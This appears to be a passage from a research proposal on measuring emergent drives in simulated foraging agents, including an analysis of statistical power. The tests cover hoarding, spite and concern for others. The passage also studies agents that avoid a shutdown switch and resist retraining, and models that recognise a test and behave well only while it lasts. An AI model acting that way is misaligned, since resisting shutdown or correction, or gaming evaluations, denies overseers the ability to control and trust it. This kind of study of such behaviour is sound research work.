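The agents are simulated foragers that gather berries for points. Each is a small network that has not been trained on human text. In the first stage, each forager learns alone to read a scoreboard that lists what currently earns points. This stage should be short, because preferences learned early can persist through later training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find one kind of object in a maze, then another. The agents still had preferences for the first object's shape or colour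 after training on the second.

### Five kinds of training

After the first stage, the foragers receive one of five kinds of training. In the table, "opponents" refers to any other foragers present, although they can also be partners.

| Training | What the forager meets | Does its problem change? | Do others learn from what it does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed task | An empty field with the same rules throughout | No | There are no others |
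| Varied tasks | Empty fields that a program makes harder as the forager improves | Yes | There are no others |
| Frozen opponents | Opponents saved from another run, in random order | No | No |
| Recorded opponents | The same saved opponents, in the order in which they developed | Yes | No |
| Live co-adaptation | Opponents that are learning at the same time | Yes | Yes |

Biologists have used a similar design. In *Host–Pathogen Coevolution*, Masri, Branca and colleagues (2015) let a bacterium evolve without the worm it infects, with worms from a frozen ancestral stock, or with worms that were also evolving. The bacteria generally kept their ability to kill worms when the worms evolved, lost some of it temporarily when the worms stayed the same, and lost it entirely without worms. But this design cannot show whether any worms that changed would have been enough, or whether the bacteria specifically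 needed worms that changed in response to them. The review *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* describes a virus that evolved faster with evolving bacteria than with unchanging ones, which leaves the same question open.

We can answer this question with a recorded sequence of opponents, the control missing from SPIRAL. The opponents still react to the new forager's moves within a game, but nothing it does affects what they learn next. *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues, 2017) used such a sequence to test simulated sumo wrestlers, bringing in saved versions of an opponent in order from least to most trained.

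The new forager has to play these games itself, although it would be simpler to train it on a recording of everything the live forager saw and did. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) paired an agent that played Atari games with one that learned from exactly the same data without playing. The passive agent generally did much worse. In most of the games they examined, its performance fell even when it started as an exact copy of a skilled player and learned from that player's games. A forager trained on a recording would therefore differ from a live one mainly because it had not played the games itself.

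Each comparison isolates something different:

| Comparison | What a difference would point to |
|---|---|
| Fixed task and varied tasks | Variety and well-paced difficulty, without company |
| Fixed task and frozen opponents | The presence of others |
| Frozen and recorded opponents | Meeting opponents as they develop, since the opponents are the same |
| Recorded opponents and live co-adaptation | Opponents that adapt to this particular forager |
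| Varied tasks and live co-adaptation | Whatever company adds to difficulty that keeps pace with the learner |

Recorded opponents developed against a different forager, so they may become too strong for the new one or stay too weak. Researchers would have to report how often each forager wins, because a large gap in win rates could also explain any difference in motivation.

### Payoffs, selection and skill

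Each of the three kinds of training with other foragers needs a different payoff. Under zero-sum payoffs, a forager earns its own berries minus the other's. Under mixed payoffs, it earns its own berries, but some bushes take two foragers to harvest, and either forager can trample the other's store. Under shared payoffs, each earns the two foragers' combined total.

The experiment also has to vary how candidates are selected. Each run trains several candidates that never play against one another, and the program regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Absolute selection ranks candidates by their own points, while relative selection ranks them by their margin over the foragers they played against.

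Three payoffs and two selection rules give six combinations, but two of them are useless. If the rewards of n players add up to zero and one player earns r, the others average −r/(n − 1). The player's margin is then

r + r/(n − 1) = r · n/(n − 1)

This margin always ranks candidates in the same order as r, so the two selection rules are equivalent under zero-sum payoffs. Under shared payoffs every margin is zero, so relative selection can't distinguish between candidates. Only mixed payoffs need both rules. That leaves four combinations of payoff and selection rule for each of the three kinds of training with others, or 12 conditions. The two solitary conditions bring the total to 14.

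The opponents should be separately trained networks, not copies of the learner, because copies would add assortment. All foragers should also have the same network size and the same amount of training. Some will still become more skilled than others, and a skilled forager may hoard more only because it is better at finding things. Researchers can save each forager at many points during training and compare the groups twice, once after equal training and once at equal scores on solitary tests of gathering and navigation. If a difference between the groups disappears at equal skill, skill may explain it.

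### Tests that separate one goal from another

Many goals can produce the same behaviour in training. An agent shows goal misgeneralisation when it remains capable in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. Researchers who study this failure test which goal an agent has learned by building a situation in which two goals that led to the same behaviour in training lead to different behaviour.

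Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had mostly learned to pursue the colour rather than the shape. Agents trained on CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level, might have learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through each time.

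In another of their games, an agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect them all before it opened the last chests. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. This agent had trained alone, so hoarding can arise without a population, which makes the solitary foragers an essential baseline.

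But this agent had always picked up keys, so it may have acted out of habit. A test for a drive also has to offer something unfamiliar.

The agent must also be capable of doing better. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following, although it could see that it was losing points. It still moved skilfully around obstacles. When they turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck, and that failure doesn't show what its goal was.

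### What to measure

After training, researchers freeze the networks and put each forager in a yard where the scoreboard shows that berries no longer count. Turning a wheel earns a few points, so the forager has something else worth doing. The researchers then run five kinds of test.

**Social value orientation.** Psychologists use this term for how much weight people give to others' outcomes relative to their own, and express it as an angle. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, define the angle for a group's rewards as

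θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

The angle describes how reward is split between an agent and the others in its group. It is 0° if only the agent earns anything, 45° if the others earn as much as it does, and 90° if only the others earn anything. McKee and colleagues gave each agent a target angle and reduced its reward in proportion to its distance from that target. In a version of Harvest, groups with a target of 90° collected about 1,550 points, while groups with a target of 0° collected about 590. The researchers chose the target angles rather than letting them evolve, so the experiment cannot show which angle a population would produce.

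The angle of the rewards an agent ends up with also reveals little about what it wants. A clumsy forager that earns 2 points while its neighbours average 10 has an angle of 79°, however selfish it is. The test should therefore let the forager choose how many points it and a stranger receive, from a range of options like these:

| Forager's points | Stranger's points | Angle, measured from 50 points each |
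|---|---|---|
| 85 | 15 | −45° |
| 100 | 50 | 0° |
| 85 | 85 | 45° |
| 50 | 100 | 90° |

These options lie on a circle. A forager that gives the stranger's points a weight of *a* does best at the point on the circle where tan θ = *a*. The deer hunters' stable weight of one third corresponds to 18°, and the fishers' weight of −0.2 to −11°. Both angles fall within the range that the standard questionnaire classes as individualistic (about −12° to 22°), so researchers should compare the angles and not the categories.

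Researchers can also use McKee and colleagues' method to check the test. They could train a few extra foragers with targets of −45°, 0° and 45°, and test them while the extra reward still applies. If the test does not rank the three groups in the order of their targets, it is not measuring what it should. McKee and colleagues did not try negative targets, which matter most for spite.

**Giving up points to harm a stranger.** *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) describes an experiment in which people could spend tokens to destroy another person's bonus. Each token spent removed five from the other person, and the spender gained nothing. A forager that gives the stranger's points a weight of *a* would give up one of its own points to remove five of the stranger's if −5*a* > 1, that is, if *a* is below −0.2. If giving up one point removes only two, it would do so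 only if *a* is below −0.5. Varying how many points are removed for each point given up therefore measures how strong the motive is.

The stranger must be new to the forager, unable to retaliate and about to leave for good. Macé and colleagues call for tests that distinguish spite from useful punishment, and punishing this stranger would have no use. The test should also not rank the agents. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (*neuralFOMO*, 2025) offered language models choices such as 5 points for themselves and 7 for a peer, or 4 for themselves and 1 for the peer. Some models gave up points to reduce a peer's advantage. But the researchers also told each model whether it was ahead or behind and let it revise its choice, which may have suggested a contest.

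A fake button would help rule out habit. *The Pain Axis* (2026) describes a test in which language models could press a button to end an internal state that the researchers considered a candidate for something like pain. The researchers offered better and better alternatives, so that the models gave up more by pressing the button, and compared it with a button that gave no real relief. In the yard, one button would destroy the stranger's points and another would visibly do nothing. A forager that presses both equally often is probably pressing out of habit.

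**Gathering beyond need.** *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) measures whether agents collect too many keys in a game with keys and chests. No more than three chests were within reach, so any keys beyond three were surplus. Researchers could similarly guarantee a forager everything it needs and count what else it stores, including unfamiliar things such as batteries. The guarantee is important because an agent that might run out has a practical reason to stockpile. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of power-seeking in communities of language models that gather resources, give them away and attack one another. But residents that ran out of resources died, so a large reserve was also sensible insurance.

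**Accepting shutdown.** The forager finds a switch that gives one point and ends its time in the yard. The wheel can still provide many points in one version of the test, but none in the other. A forager that avoids shutdown only as a means to other goals should press the switch only when the wheel is empty, while one with a drive to keep going should avoid it in both versions. But as Krakovna and Kramar's result suggests, a forager may stay for something in the yard that the researchers never considered. Comparing foragers from different kinds of training in the same yard reduces this problem but does not remove it.

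**Resistance to retraining.** Finally, researchers resume training on a solitary task in which each surplus battery loses the agent a tenth of a point, and count the steps until hoarding falls by half. They also teach every forager a harmless habit, such as circling a post before leaving home, and measure how long it takes to disappear under the same penalty. This comparison helps distinguish a persistent drive from slow learning. The penalty matters because Brown and Young's second stage did not discourage agents from pursuing the first object, which may be why that object kept its value.

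Brown and Young also offer a way to put different outcomes on one scale. They placed 24 objects in mazes two at a time, recorded which one each agent reached first, and gave each object a score such that

P(A before B) = 1/(1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

An object that scores one point higher than another should be chosen over it 73% of the time. The scores correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the pairs held back for checking. The same method could show whether a forager prefers a full store to a stranger's loss.

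### Old games, recognised tests and borrowed habits

A forager may keep hoarding because it has not detected that the game has changed. Shah and colleagues found behavior that could reflect either a drive or this kind of mistake. Their agents earned points for apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained in 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone. They could see the whole grid but had little experience without monsters. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had that experience, and once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields no more often than an agent moving at random.

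Giving the foragers practice in worlds where hoarding is useless would train away the drive the test should detect. They should practise on something unrelated instead. For example, pulling a lever might earn points only when the scoreboard shows that it will. If a forager stops pulling the lever as soon as the scoreboard changes but goes on hoarding, it can read the scoreboard, so misunderstanding is a less likely explanation for the hoarding.

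An agent may also recognise the test and behave well until it is over. This is unlikely for small networks trained only on fields and berries, but it is a serious problem for language models. Researchers can hide the choices inside ordinary tasks and check whether behaviour changes when the setting looks more like a test. Looking inside the network can help, but one internal measurement is not enough. In CoinRun, the part of the network that estimates future reward gave the highest values next to the end wall. The agent walked through the wall and kept going, so a researcher who had read only the estimates would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

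Starting with untrained networks avoids the third problem, imitation of human text. But the results might not apply to language models, so a second version of the experiment should train those. Language models already have habits before this training, so researchers should test each model before and after it. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), for example, some models punished generous contributors in the first round, before anyone had punished the models.

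Language models' answers also depend on how researchers ask. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) found that models' measured social value orientation varied with the prompt and the order of the options. Assigning a more prosocial orientation generally made the models more willing to keep a shared pot growing instead of ending the game and taking the larger share. A model can therefore act out an orientation it has been told to have. The test should use several neutral descriptions, shuffle the options and assign the model no character.

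Downes and colleagues suggest a further control for models that respond to a game's description instead of its rules. One group plays a game in which running out of resources removes a player. Another plays with the same arithmetic and feedback, but running out has no consequence. If both groups behave alike, the description is probably guiding them.

### How many training runs?

Two foragers from the same kind of training can turn out differently by chance, because they started with different random weights. The experiment therefore has to compare many separately trained foragers. Testing one forager 10,000 times measures that forager precisely but still covers only one training run. Agents trained in the same live population also influence one another, so a population of 30 provides only one independent result.

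Suppose two kinds of training produce average angles that differ by d standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how much separate runs of the same training vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs needed for each kind is roughly

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d²

For a difference of one standard deviation, this gives 15.7 runs of each kind. Researchers also have to estimate the standard deviation from the same runs, which raises the number to 17. If the standard deviation is 10°, 17 runs of each kind would usually reveal a difference of 10°, while detecting a difference of 5° would take 64.

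The whole experiment needs 238 runs, 17 for each of the 14 conditions. Each set of recorded opponents should come from a different live run, because if all 17 foragers met the same opponents, the results would show only the effect of those particular opponents. A smaller first experiment could compare just three conditions (varied tasks, recorded opponents and live co-adaptation), all with mixed payoffs and absolute selection. It would need 51 runs.

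Many published experiments are smaller. Masri and colleagues had up to ten populations per treatment, which would detect a difference of one standard deviation only a little more than half the time. Brown and Young trained one agent on each sequence of goals. This works well for finding patterns across many kinds of training, but it can't show how much two runs with the same sequence would differ.

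Using five measures also makes a striking result more likely to occur by chance, so researchers should choose the main comparisons in advance. If they test all five measures and divide the 5% risk of a false positive among them, they need about 25 runs of each kind instead of 17.

### Which results would favour each view?

| View | Results that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Agents get their core motivations from one another | At equal skill, foragers trained with others hoard unfamiliar things and avoid shutdown more than foragers trained on varied tasks. They do so under all payoffs, and retraining removes the behaviour slowly. |
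| Competition selects for selfish or spiteful agents | Foragers pay to harm strangers after training with zero-sum payoffs or relative selection, but not after training with mixed payoffs and absolute selection. |
| Interdependence selects for concern for others | Foragers trained with mixed payoffs and absolute selection give up points to help strangers, and solitary foragers do not. |
| Other agents make no special difference | Live co-adaptation and varied tasks produce nearly the same amount of hoarding and avoidance of shutdown, and foragers neither help nor harm others once it stops paying. |

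Comparing frozen, recorded and live opponents would show how these effects arise. If relative selection makes foragers equally spiteful against all three, the scoring rule and the chance to do harm are enough to produce spite. Spite that works by frightening off rivals should depend more on live opponents, which can learn to keep away. Concern for others should also be stronger with live partners if it spreads because those partners notice it and work harder. Ngo's argument gives less reason to expect a difference between recorded and live opponents, because allies and reserves are useful against both.

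Concern that appears only when the foragers share payoffs would be weaker evidence for the interdependence view, because the designers would already have rewarded each forager for the other's berries. Experimenters would still learn something by testing whether the concern extends to strangers and lasts after the shared reward ends.

The fourth view is the hardest to confirm, because it predicts no difference, and a small experiment can easily miss a real one. With 17 runs of each kind, the 95% confidence interval around a measured difference extends about 0.7 standard deviations in each direction. Even if the two averages were identical, researchers could not rule out a moderate effect. With 64 runs of each kind, the interval shrinks to about 0.35 standard deviations in each direction. Researchers would have to decide beforehand the largest difference they would ignore.
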